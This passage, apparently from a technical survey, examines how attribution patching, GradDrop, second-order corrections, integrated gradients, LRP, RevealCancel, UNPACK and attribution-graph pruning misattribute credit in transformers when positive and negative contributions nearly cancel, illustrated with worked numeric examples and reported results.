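| 1.8 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −2 |

The gradient estimate doubles the MLP's response in every row, because the slope of a square at its endpoint is twice its average slope. The relative error grows as the two paths come closer to cancelling. In the 0.6 row, the estimate is off by a fifth. In the 1.8 row, it is zero even though the update adds 0.9 to the logit, so ranking components by this score would put attention last.

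A much smaller error can have the same result. Suppose the direct effect is $D$ and the total effect is $T$, so that later components contribute $-(D - T)$. Overestimating their response by a fraction $\epsilon$ lowers the estimated total by $\epsilon(D/T - 1)$ times its true value. With $D = 3$ and $T = 0.5$, $D/T - 1$ is 5, so a 20% overestimate of the MLP's response brings attention's score to zero.

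### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' repair, GradDrop, removes one layer's paths at a time so that they can't cancel the others:

1. Run both prompts forward and keep the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer. During the backward pass, set the gradient on that layer's contribution to the stream to zero. This deletes every path through the layer and leaves the remaining paths unchanged. It is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its original value.
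3. Multiply the altered gradient by each component's change in activation, and take the absolute value.
4. Repeat for every layer, add the results and divide by $L - 1$, where $L$ is the number of layers.

For one pair of prompts, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|(a' - a)\cdot\nabla^{(\ell)}M(a)\big|$$

where $\nabla^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient with layer $\ell$ dropped. The divisor is $L - 1$ because a component's estimate is zero when the sweep reaches its own layer. GradDrop needs $L$ backward passes on top of the usual cost, or the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ if the program reuses intermediate results. It doesn't need any more forward passes.

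Suppose the model has 12 layers, attention writes 1.8 in layer 3, the curved response comes from layer 4, and no other layer responds. The estimate is 1.8 with layer 4 dropped and zero in the other eleven cases, so the GradDrop score is $1.8/11 = 0.16$. Attention is no longer at the bottom of the ranking, but its score is still far below the true effect of 0.9. With a write of 3, the score is $(3 + 10 \times 2)/11 = 2.1$, about four times the true effect, so GradDrop doesn't correct an estimate that was already too large.

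Those errors matter less for how Kramár and colleagues intend to use the estimate. They rank components by it and then patch them exactly, starting with the highest-ranked. An inflated score wastes one forward pass, but a component far down the list may never be tested.

GradDrop in this form can't help with cancellation inside a sequential block. It drops a layer's attention and MLP together, which removes both the attention's direct path and its path through the MLP. Dropping one sublayer at a time would separate the two paths but take about twice the compute. Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia models, which don't have this problem because their parallel blocks have no path from attention to the MLP of the same layer.

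### How good is the evidence for cancellation?

Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation among the neurons that GradDrop recovered. They used Pythia-12B and one pair of prompts about which country a city (Barcelona or Beijing) is in. For each neuron, they divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that later components cancel most of the neuron's direct effect.

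Two of the three highlighted neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, and 0 among all neurons, because neurons before the last position can't affect the output directly. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, overestimating the later response by 23% would hide the first neuron, and overestimating it by 9% would hide the second. The third neuron had a ratio of 0, so it has no direct effect to cancel. Either two of its indirect paths opposed each other, or plain attribution patching missed it for another reason.

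Two neurons on one pair of prompts show that this failure happens in a real model, but not how often. It also seems to depend on the prompt. When Kramár and colleagues averaged scores over many prompt pairs, GradDrop helped less, presumably because a component whose paths cancel on one pair still scores highly on others. They take the absolute value on each pair before averaging, so that positive and negative effects on different pairs don't cancel in the average. They recommend GradDrop for single pairs but not for larger sets of prompts.

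### Saturated attention

Most of the improvement for attention components came from fixing a different failure, which can occur with only one path. Attention weights come from a softmax, which is nearly flat when one position has almost all the weight. If only one position's score $s$ varies, its weight is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$. At $s = 6$ the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching a key lowers the score to 0, the weight falls by almost 0.5, but the gradient estimate of the fall is 0.015, 34 times too small.

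Dropping other layers wouldn't change that slope. Kramár and colleagues instead recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use gradients only from the weights onward. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. This correction and GradDrop together make up their method, AtP\*.

### Adding the second-order term

A more general approach is to estimate the curvature that the gradient leaves out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, extend the approximation by one term. With $\delta = a' - a$,

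$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. The program never has to build this matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$ and differentiates the result again, which gives $H\delta$ with one additional backward pass.

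In the example, $H$ is $-5/9$, and removing attention's write of 3 gives $\delta = -3$. The first-order term is $+2$ and the second-order term is $-2.5$, so their sum is $-0.5$, the true change. For a write of 1.8, the terms are 0 and $-0.9$, and their sum again equals the true change. The correction is exact here only because the response is quadratic.

A curvature correction to the gradient estimate has to use the curvature of everything downstream of the neuron. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature made the estimates worse. They class AtP\* as a method that uses only local information, but its GradDrop step changes the gradient through whole later layers. They also compare their method with their own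 version of AtP\*, but their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original procedure, so the comparison provides little evidence about the original.

To decide which components need correcting, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In the example, this score is 1.25 for a write of 3 and infinite for a write of 1.8. Near-cancellation makes the first-order estimate small, so the score is well suited to flagging it. But a trivial component can also score high if its second-order term is tiny and its first-order estimate is even smaller. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that far off.

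The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the fact task, the model completes a factual sentence. In the five-step version, the program splits the change into five parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each.

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
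|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |

On the name task, the correction removes most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M, where the patch changes the activations so much that a single second-order step overshoots and doubles the error. On facts, the estimates remain poor with every method.

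Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 is one of the rescued components. Its true effect on the name task is 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimates it at 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Cancelling paths could explain the underestimate, but a saturated softmax in a later layer could equally explain it. Zhang and Wang don't separate the direct effect from the indirect effect, so their results show how much error comes from curvature, but not how much of that error was magnified by cancellation.

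Computing time is a bigger problem for this method than the reported timings suggest. An exact patch measures a component's true effect with one forward pass. A correction that needs two backward passes for each component separately, or ten for the five-step version, is therefore slower than exact patching. It can save time only if one calculation covers many components.

Zhang and Wang describe such a batched version, which changes every component at once and reads off each one's share. The share of component $i$ is then

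$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

and only the term with $j = i$ belongs to the effect of patching that component alone. The other terms are interactions with the rest of the network, and where updates cancel they can be large. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, write out these extra terms for a related estimate. They multiply the changes by random signs, so that the interactions average out over many repetitions, though each repetition adds to the cost.

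### What integrated gradients repair

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with its average along the straight line from the original activation to the replacement:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

The two sides are equal by the fundamental theorem of calculus, as long as only this component changes. In the example, the slope $1 - \tfrac{5}{9}a$ averages $1/6$ between 0 and 3, which gives the true effect of 0.5. For a write of 1.8, the average slope is 0.5 and the result is 0.9. With enough steps, the method also handles the saturated softmax, because the line passes through the steep part of the curve. It therefore corrects errors from curvature and saturation, including those that cancellation magnifies.

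In practice, the integral is approximated by a sum over a limited number of steps. More steps should reduce the error to zero, but for Pythia-410M on names it was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Something other than the step size must account for most of the remaining error.

When applied to one component at a time, the method is also slower than exact patching, which gives the same number directly. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes.

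A variant that takes less compute moves all components along their lines together, so ten steps are enough for the whole network. The scores then no longer equal the effects of separate patches. Suppose the MLP cancels attention's update $a$ in proportion to another component's output $b$, by writing $-\tfrac{5}{6}ab$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the logit is again 0.5. Removing attention alone lowers it by 0.5, and removing $b$ alone raises it by 2.5. If both move to zero together, integrated gradients give attention a score of 1.75 and $b$ a score of $-1.25$. The scores add up to the right total, but attention's score falls between its total effect of 0.5 and its direct effect of 3, because the method splits the interaction evenly between attention and $b$.

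Even a perfect integral gives only the total effect, so, like exact patching, it can't distinguish a small update from a large one that was mostly cancelled. The choice of replacement can also hide the component completely. In the version with the curved response, the logit is 0.5 both when attention writes 3 and when it writes 0.6. If the replacement from the other prompt is 0.6, the slopes between the two values average to zero, and the true total effect of the patch is also zero. The patch's direct effect is $-2.4$, so comparing the direct and total effects would still reveal the cancellation.

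### Using exact measurements to correct the rest

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method makes no assumption about the cause of the errors. Within one prompt, it exactly patches a small sample of components chosen to cover the full range of estimates. It then adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched component, and uses the rest of the budget to exactly patch the components with the highest estimates.

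With 256 measurements for each MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same running time was used only to measure the components with the highest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the high-scoring components instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

This reduces the typical error, but a component with cancelling paths has an unusually large one. In the earlier example, the write of 1.8 had an estimate of 0 and an error of 0.9, and a small shift shared by thousands of neurons would barely change either. The component also has one of the lowest estimates, so the method won't select it for an exact patch. A sample of 64 of the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma layer would include any given neuron less than once in 200 attempts. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues report that both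 approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so the gain comes from the many small ones.

A second version learns each component's usual error from earlier prompts of the same task. It cut the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task. On the earlier prompts, the method measures the heads with the highest estimates, which were only 13% to 18% of heads on factual completion. It would probably not measure a head whose paths cancel on every prompt. If a head's paths cancel on only some prompts, the method would mostly measure it on the others, where its error may be quite different.

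A check that doesn't use gradients is a better safeguard against missed components. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components and, for each low-ranked component, compare the average effect of subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. The difference estimates the component's own effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit on the size of any missed effect. Interactions bias the estimate in proportion to the share of components in each subset, so small subsets are safer where updates cancel.

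### Redundancy

Gradient rankings can also disagree with ablation when components are redundant, which calls for a different remedy. In the preprint *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort short lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked each model's 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLPs) twice, once by gradient size and once by how much accuracy fell under mean ablation.

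The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. Correlations for individual sorting models ranged from $-0.18$ to 0.64. Ye calls components that matter more than their gradients suggest "Hidden Heroes" and those that matter less "Gradient Bloats". In the sorting models, the Bloats were mostly heads in the second layer, and the Heroes were mostly in the last layer.

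Ye measured the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights, which indicates how much a small change in those weights would alter the loss. Unlike an attribution patching score, this gradient isn't multiplied by a change in activation, so it doesn't estimate the effect of removing the component. On the sorting task, the gradients were also about three times as large in the second layer as in the last, so the ranking partly reflects depth. The low correlation is a good reason not to prune a network by gradient size, but it is weak evidence against attribution patching.

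The joint ablations are more informative. Removing one Bloat from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. The joint drop is 14 times the average single drop. Ye describes it as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that prediction should be the sum of the single drops. An average of 3.5 heads per model met the cutoff for a Bloat, so if the joint test removed those heads, the single drops would sum to about 11 points and the joint drop would be about four times that.

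When two components are redundant, so that either is enough to produce the answer, the gradient for each can be zero even without opposing updates. Exact patching of either one also gives zero, so dropping layers, adding a curvature term or integrating along a line would all correctly give the same result. Only removing both together shows that the prediction depends on them.

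## How should credit be divided when positive and negative terms nearly cancel?

Several attribution methods pass credit backward through the network by dividing it among the terms of each sum in proportion to their signed values. This works badly when the terms nearly cancel, because each share is a term divided by a small total. If attention contributes $+3$ and the MLP contributes $-2.5$, one unit of credit becomes 6 units for attention and $-5$ for the MLP. If the MLP contributes $-2.95$ instead, the shares are 60 and $-59$.

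If each term $z_i$ receives a share $c z_i$ and the shares add up to 1, then $c = 1/\sum z_i$, which grows without limit in magnitude as the sum approaches zero. A rule that prevents this growth must either leave some credit unassigned or use shares that aren't proportional to the terms.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) began as a way to score the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to score attention heads. LRP starts with the output, such as a logit, and works backward one layer at a time. If a value $z = \sum_i z_i$ has credit $R$, the basic rule gives each term

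$$R_i = \frac{z_i}{z + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z)}\,R$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for the operations in a transformer that aren't sums. A nonlinear function with one input passes all its credit to that input, and so does normalisation. A product of two factors gives half to each.

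When a sublayer adds its update $a$ to the stream $x$, both terms have a weight of 1. The basic rule then divides the credit separately at each coordinate $i$ (leaving out the sign of $\epsilon$):

$$R(x_i) = \frac{x_i}{x_i + a_i + \epsilon}\,R_i, \qquad R(a_i) = \frac{a_i}{x_i + a_i + \epsilon}\,R_i$$

In the running example, the credit to divide is the logit, 0.5. Multiplying it by the shares of 6 and $-5$ gives attention 3 and the MLP $-2.5$, the same as their DLA scores. But LRP then passes the MLP's $-2.5$ back to what the MLP read. In the responding version, the MLP read attention's update, so attention's credit falls to $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, its total effect. In the independent version, the $-2.5$ goes to other content, and attention's credit stays at 3.

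LRP also gives 0.5 for the curved response $-\tfrac{5}{18}a^2$, where gradient times activation gave $-2$, because it passes back the MLP's actual output instead of its slope. This requires sending credit through the MLP, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations for transformers omitted this step. Without it, attention would keep a credit of 3 in both versions.

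The product rule matters for gated MLPs, where closed gates produce much of the cancellation. If a neuron with a closed gate writes $-0.54$ along the readout direction, half of that negative credit goes to the components that supplied the reading and half to the components that closed the gate.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP's scores for input tokens by replacing tokens in order of importance and measuring how quickly the prediction weakened. On next-word prediction with Llama 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.9 and gradient times input scored 0.2. This result is good evidence for the token scores, but the test doesn't measure how AttnLRP divides credit between attention and the MLP.

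### When a small sum causes trouble

Dividing by 0.5 did no harm in the running example because the incoming credit was also 0.5. The terms' credit stays under control whenever the incoming credit shrinks along with the sum. The DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), reports that the original LRP rules without a stabiliser are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) similarly computes a version of LRP for transformers as each input times a modified gradient. This form avoids dividing by the sum.

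Dividing credit in proportion to the terms causes problems when a value near zero receives a lot of credit, as an attention score can. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a score of 0.05 gets 99% of the weight if the only other score is $-5$. If the 0.05 is the sum of $+3$ and $-2.95$, those terms receive 60 and $-59$ times its credit. Two such steps in a row could turn one unit of credit into 3,600.

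Achtibat and colleagues avoid this by leaving some of the softmax's credit unassigned, so that a score near zero receives almost none. They report that most earlier variants, which passed back all the credit at this step, could be severely unstable.

A neuron's constant bias raises the same choice. Suppose a neuron's input is $3 - 2.95 + 1$, where the 1 is the bias, and the method has one unit of credit to divide. If the bias keeps its share, the other two terms get 2.86 and $-2.81$. If those two terms must absorb all the credit, they get 60 and $-59$, so strict conservation can cause the instability.

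### A stabiliser or separate signs

A large enough stabiliser $\epsilon$ can limit the shares. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the terms $+3$ and $-2.95$ get 20 and $-19.7$ instead of 60 and $-59$, but two thirds of the credit disappears. Achtibat and colleagues keep $\epsilon$ far below the size of the sum so that it absorbs almost no credit. At that size it prevents division by zero but does little to limit the shares when terms nearly cancel.

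Another variant of LRP treats positive and negative terms separately. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, describe it as giving $\alpha$ times the credit to the positive terms and $\beta$ times to the negative ones, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ to preserve the total. Written with the negative sign of the opposing credit, the rule is

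$$R_i = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_i^+}{\sum_j z_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_i^-}{\sum_j z_j^-}\right)R$$

where $z_i^+$ is the term if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $z_i^-$ is the same for negative terms. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the shares are 2 and $-1$ whether the opposing term is $-2.5$ or $-2.95$.

This keeps the total and the signs, and the shares stay bounded. However, the shares would also be 2 and $-1$ if the opposing term were $-0.01$, so they don't measure how strong that term was. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes the opposing term from the explanation.

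### RevealCancel

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method explains how an output differs from its value on a reference input, such as an image of all zeros. Its simpler rule for nonlinear functions, Rescale, multiplies the positive and negative parts of the input by the same factor. Its RevealCancel rule instead measures each part's effect with and without the other.

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

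$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \max(0,\; i_1 - i_2)$$

If $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 2.5$, with a reference of zero for both, the output is 2.5. The neuron that computes the maximum receives $+3$ and $-2.5$ and outputs 0.5. Rescale divides this 0.5 into $+3$ for $i_1$ and $-2.5$ for $i_2$. Since the network subtracts the neuron's output, $i_1$ gets $3 - 3 = 0$ and $i_2$ gets 2.5. But setting either input to zero would make the output zero, so a score of zero for $i_1$ is misleading.

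RevealCancel averages two measurements for each part:

| Part | Change in the neuron's output if added first | If added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+3$ | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| $-2.5$ | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 |

The averages still add up to 0.5. Now $i_1$ gets $3 - 1.75 = 1.25$ and $i_2$ gets 1.25, half of the output each.

RevealCancel helps only where the function is nonlinear. In a plain sum, adding 3 has the same effect before or after subtracting 2.5, so the rule gives $+3$ and $-2.5$ again and changes nothing where an update joins the residual stream. Even at the neuron in the example, it only roughly halves the amplification, giving shares of 30.5 and $-29.5$ when the terms are $+3$ and $-2.95$.

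RevealCancel can also give credit to noise. Suppose a neuron's output is $\max(0, x - 2)$. Terms of $+3$ and $-2.5$ sum to $0.5$, so the output is zero, and Rescale gives both terms zero credit. RevealCancel gives them $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, because the neuron would have responded without the negative term. This is useful if the negative term is suppressing a real signal, but misleading if both terms are noise.

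Shrikumar and colleagues saw both effects in a network trained on simulated DNA. When the network had to detect whether two short patterns were both present, Rescale sometimes missed one of them. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers too produced noisier scores than keeping Rescale there. Their other experiment used handwritten digits, so neither experiment shows how well RevealCancel works in a transformer.

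### Non-negative shares

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid negative shares completely. If a state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_j$, they score each vector by how close it is to the sum:

$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Each vector's share is its proximity divided by the total proximity. Starting from the final state, the method keeps connections whose share exceeds a threshold and follows them backward.

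In the running example, the MLP adds $(-2.5, 1)$ to a stream of $(3, 5)$, which gives $(0.5, 6)$. The sum has length 6.5 by this measure. The earlier stream is 3.5 away from it, so its proximity is 3. The MLP's update is 8 away, so its proximity is zero. The earlier stream therefore gets all the credit, although the MLP removed five sixths of attention's contribution to the logit.

The shares are between 0 and 1 and normally add up to 1. But if the sum is shorter than both of its parts, as when the only terms are $+3$ and $-2.5$, both proximities are zero and the shares are undefined. This should be rare when a small update is added to a much longer residual stream vector.

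A more serious limitation is that the shares don't depend on which token the researcher wants to explain. An update that makes the correct answer more likely can get the same share as one that makes it less likely. However, Ferrando and Voita's method is fast, taking 5 seconds on 50 examples of the name task with GPT-2 small, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated patching method. It found most of the known heads, along with several that were active on nearly every prompt.

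*The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside path patching, also notes that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits. The method's advantage is that it doesn't need pairs of matched prompts.

### Tracing credit through lookups

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, a preprint from three researchers at Leiden University, combine signed credit with a limit on how much each step can amplify it. Their method, UNPACK, treats attention and MLPs as the same kind of operation:

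$$\mathrm{output} = \sum_i \phi(S)_i\,U_i$$

Each entry $i$ has a score $S_i$ and a value $U_i$, and the function $\phi$ turns the scores into weights on the values. For an attention head, the entries are positions in the text and $\phi$ is the softmax. For an MLP, they are neurons, $\phi$ is the activation function and the values are the neurons' output weights. UNPACK keeps the weights from the actual run and works backward:

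1. Give each component its DLA score for the chosen logit, after subtracting the average over the vocabulary.
2. Divide a component's credit among its entries, according to how much each one wrote along the relevant direction. For components reached later in the process, this is the direction of the sublayer's own output.
3. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced its score or value. For attention, a third goes back through the query, a third through the key and a third through the value. For an MLP, all of it goes back through the neuron's input.
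4. Repeat until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

Both divisions use a floor in the denominator. For terms $r_j$, the denominator has the sign of their sum and the size

$$\max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\; 0.8\sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

The shares' absolute values therefore add up to at most $1/0.8 = 1.25$. For terms of $+3$ and $-2.5$, the gross is 5.5, so the denominator is 4.4 instead of 0.5. The table compares this with the other rules, using $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ for the separate-signs rule.

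| Rule | Shares of $+3$ and $-2.5$ | Shares of $+3$ and $-2.95$ | Credit passed on | Keeps signs | Limits shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6, −5 | 60, −59 | All | Yes | No |
| Stabiliser of 0.1 | 5, −4.2 | 20, −19.7 | 83%, then 33% | Yes | Yes, but loosely |
| Separate signs | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | All | Yes | Yes |
| RevealCancel at a ReLU | 3.5, −2.5 | 30.5, −29.5 | All | Yes | No |
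| Information Flow Routes | Undefined | Undefined | All, when defined | No | Yes |
| UNPACK's floor | 0.68, −0.57 | 0.63, −0.62 | 11%, then 1% | Yes | Yes |

Chen and colleagues say that UNPACK conserves credit up to the floor, but the floor applies whenever the gross is more than 1.25 times the net. In a sum with strong cancellation, most of the credit is lost. The final token scores don't show this loss because UNPACK divides them by the total positive credit.

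The missing credit can affect comparisons between routes. If the MLP reads attention's update as part of a sum that nearly cancels, only a small part of the MLP's $-2.5$ goes back to the components that wrote the sum. Attention's net credit could then stay too close to its direct credit of 3.

### How well UNPACK agrees with ablation

UNPACK's interaction scores predict the effects of ablation well in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An interaction score measures how strongly one component affects the scores inside a later one. Chen and colleagues added up each component's interaction scores, then subtracted its output from the input of every later attention sublayer or every later MLP. Within a layer, the rank correlation between this total and the resulting rise in perplexity was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

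Each layer's correlation comes from only about five components, chosen to cover the range of scores. More importantly, UNPACK calculates interaction scores before it passes any credit backward. These scores have no sign and don't use the floor, so the correlations can't show whether UNPACK divides credit correctly when terms cancel.

In a smaller experiment on 15 short prompts, Chen and colleagues tested the floor by removing input tokens in order of their scores. Without the floor, removing high-scoring tokens first did more damage than removing low-scoring ones first on only 53% of prompts, which is about chance. With a floor of 0.2 or more, removing high-scoring tokens first did more damage on every prompt. The floor is therefore necessary for UNPACK, but 0.8 isn't a special value, since the exact setting made little difference.

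On a similar test with 300 sentences, UNPACK scored 0.085, Information Flow Routes scored 0.084 and AttnLRP scored 0.066. Information Flow Routes assigns no negative scores but did almost as well as UNPACK, which suggests that this test depends little on getting the signs right.

Signs matter more in the name task, where some heads suppress a repeated name. In three of five Pythia models, UNPACK gave the second occurrence of the name negative credit for predicting that name, as expected from the known mechanism. Information Flow Routes can't produce a negative score. These results all come from GPT-2 small and Pythia, which have no gated MLPs, so they don't show how UNPACK would handle the contraction from closed gates.

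### Removing the task from the prompt

High credit doesn't show that a component is specific to a task. Chen and colleagues found this by tracing credit on the name task and then on matched prompts with three different names, where there was no repeated name to suppress. They started from the heads in GPT-2 small that suppress the repeated name and recorded how much credit went back to each earlier head:

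| Earlier head | Share of credit, name repeated | Share, no repeated name | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | 4.4% | 0.2% | 97%, then 56% |
| Layer 5, head 5 | 3.0% | 0.3% | 95%, then 57% |
| Layer 0, head 1 | 10.8% | 14.7% | 100% on both |
| Layer 0, head 10 | 12.1% | 9.1% | 100% on both |

Earlier patching work had identified the heads in layers 3 and 5 as repetition detectors. When the repetition was removed, these heads lost more than 90% of their share, while the layer-0 heads kept theirs. Chen and colleagues compare layer-0 components to a bias term because they contribute whether or not the task is present in the prompt.

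But a component can be necessary even if its credit doesn't change with the task. Earlier work identified both layer-0 heads in the table as detectors of repeated tokens, so they may contribute to this task while also doing something else on every prompt. The comparison can show which components' credit changes, but ablation is needed to find out whether the model depends on the others.

The result also depends on the choice of matched prompt. Ferrando and Voita showed this with GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer must be greater than 32. Earlier work had used a matched prompt with a starting year ending in 01, and the important heads stayed almost the same, which makes sense because the model still has to rule out 00. When Ferrando and Voita used one ending in 00 instead, the heads for comparing numbers became less important.

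### Opposing edges in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs keep opposing terms separate instead of dividing credit between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing a model's MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each edge between features is the earlier feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the later one. Attention patterns and normalisation denominators stay fixed at their values from the actual run, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

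If a feature receives $+3$ from one source and $-2.5$ from another, the graph shows both numbers without dividing them by their sum, 0.5, so neither is amplified or lost. However, the full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it before interpreting it.

Pruning does divide credit, but by absolute size. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The $+3$ and $-2.5$ become 0.55 and 0.45. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of one node on another over all routes is

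$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps those that account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes.

Taking absolute values prevents strong opposing edges from being removed. It also keeps a feature whose effects on the output cancel across different routes, even though a gradient could score that feature at zero. However, such a feature looks influential even if its total effect is small.

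Pruning can also remove most of the net support for an output. Suppose twelve features feed a logit directly. One adds 3, one subtracts 2.9 and the other ten add 0.2 each, for a total of 2.1. The two large features make up 75% of the sum of absolute values, so an 80% cutoff keeps them and only two of the small ones. The kept edges add up to 0.5, less than a quarter of the total. A reader could detect this by comparing the sum of the kept edges with the node's full input.

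Ameisen and colleagues checked the influence scores by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the change in the later feature's activation was 0.72. They compared absolute sizes, so the result supports using influence to find important features but does not show whether the effects have the right sign.

The graph includes only active features, so it omits some opposing inputs even before pruning. If a feature needs a total input of at least 1 to activate, inputs of $+3$ and $-2.5$ leave it inactive. The graph then shows neither the feature nor the $-2.5$ input that suppressed it. To find that input, a researcher would have to guess which feature is missing and calculate its inputs separately.
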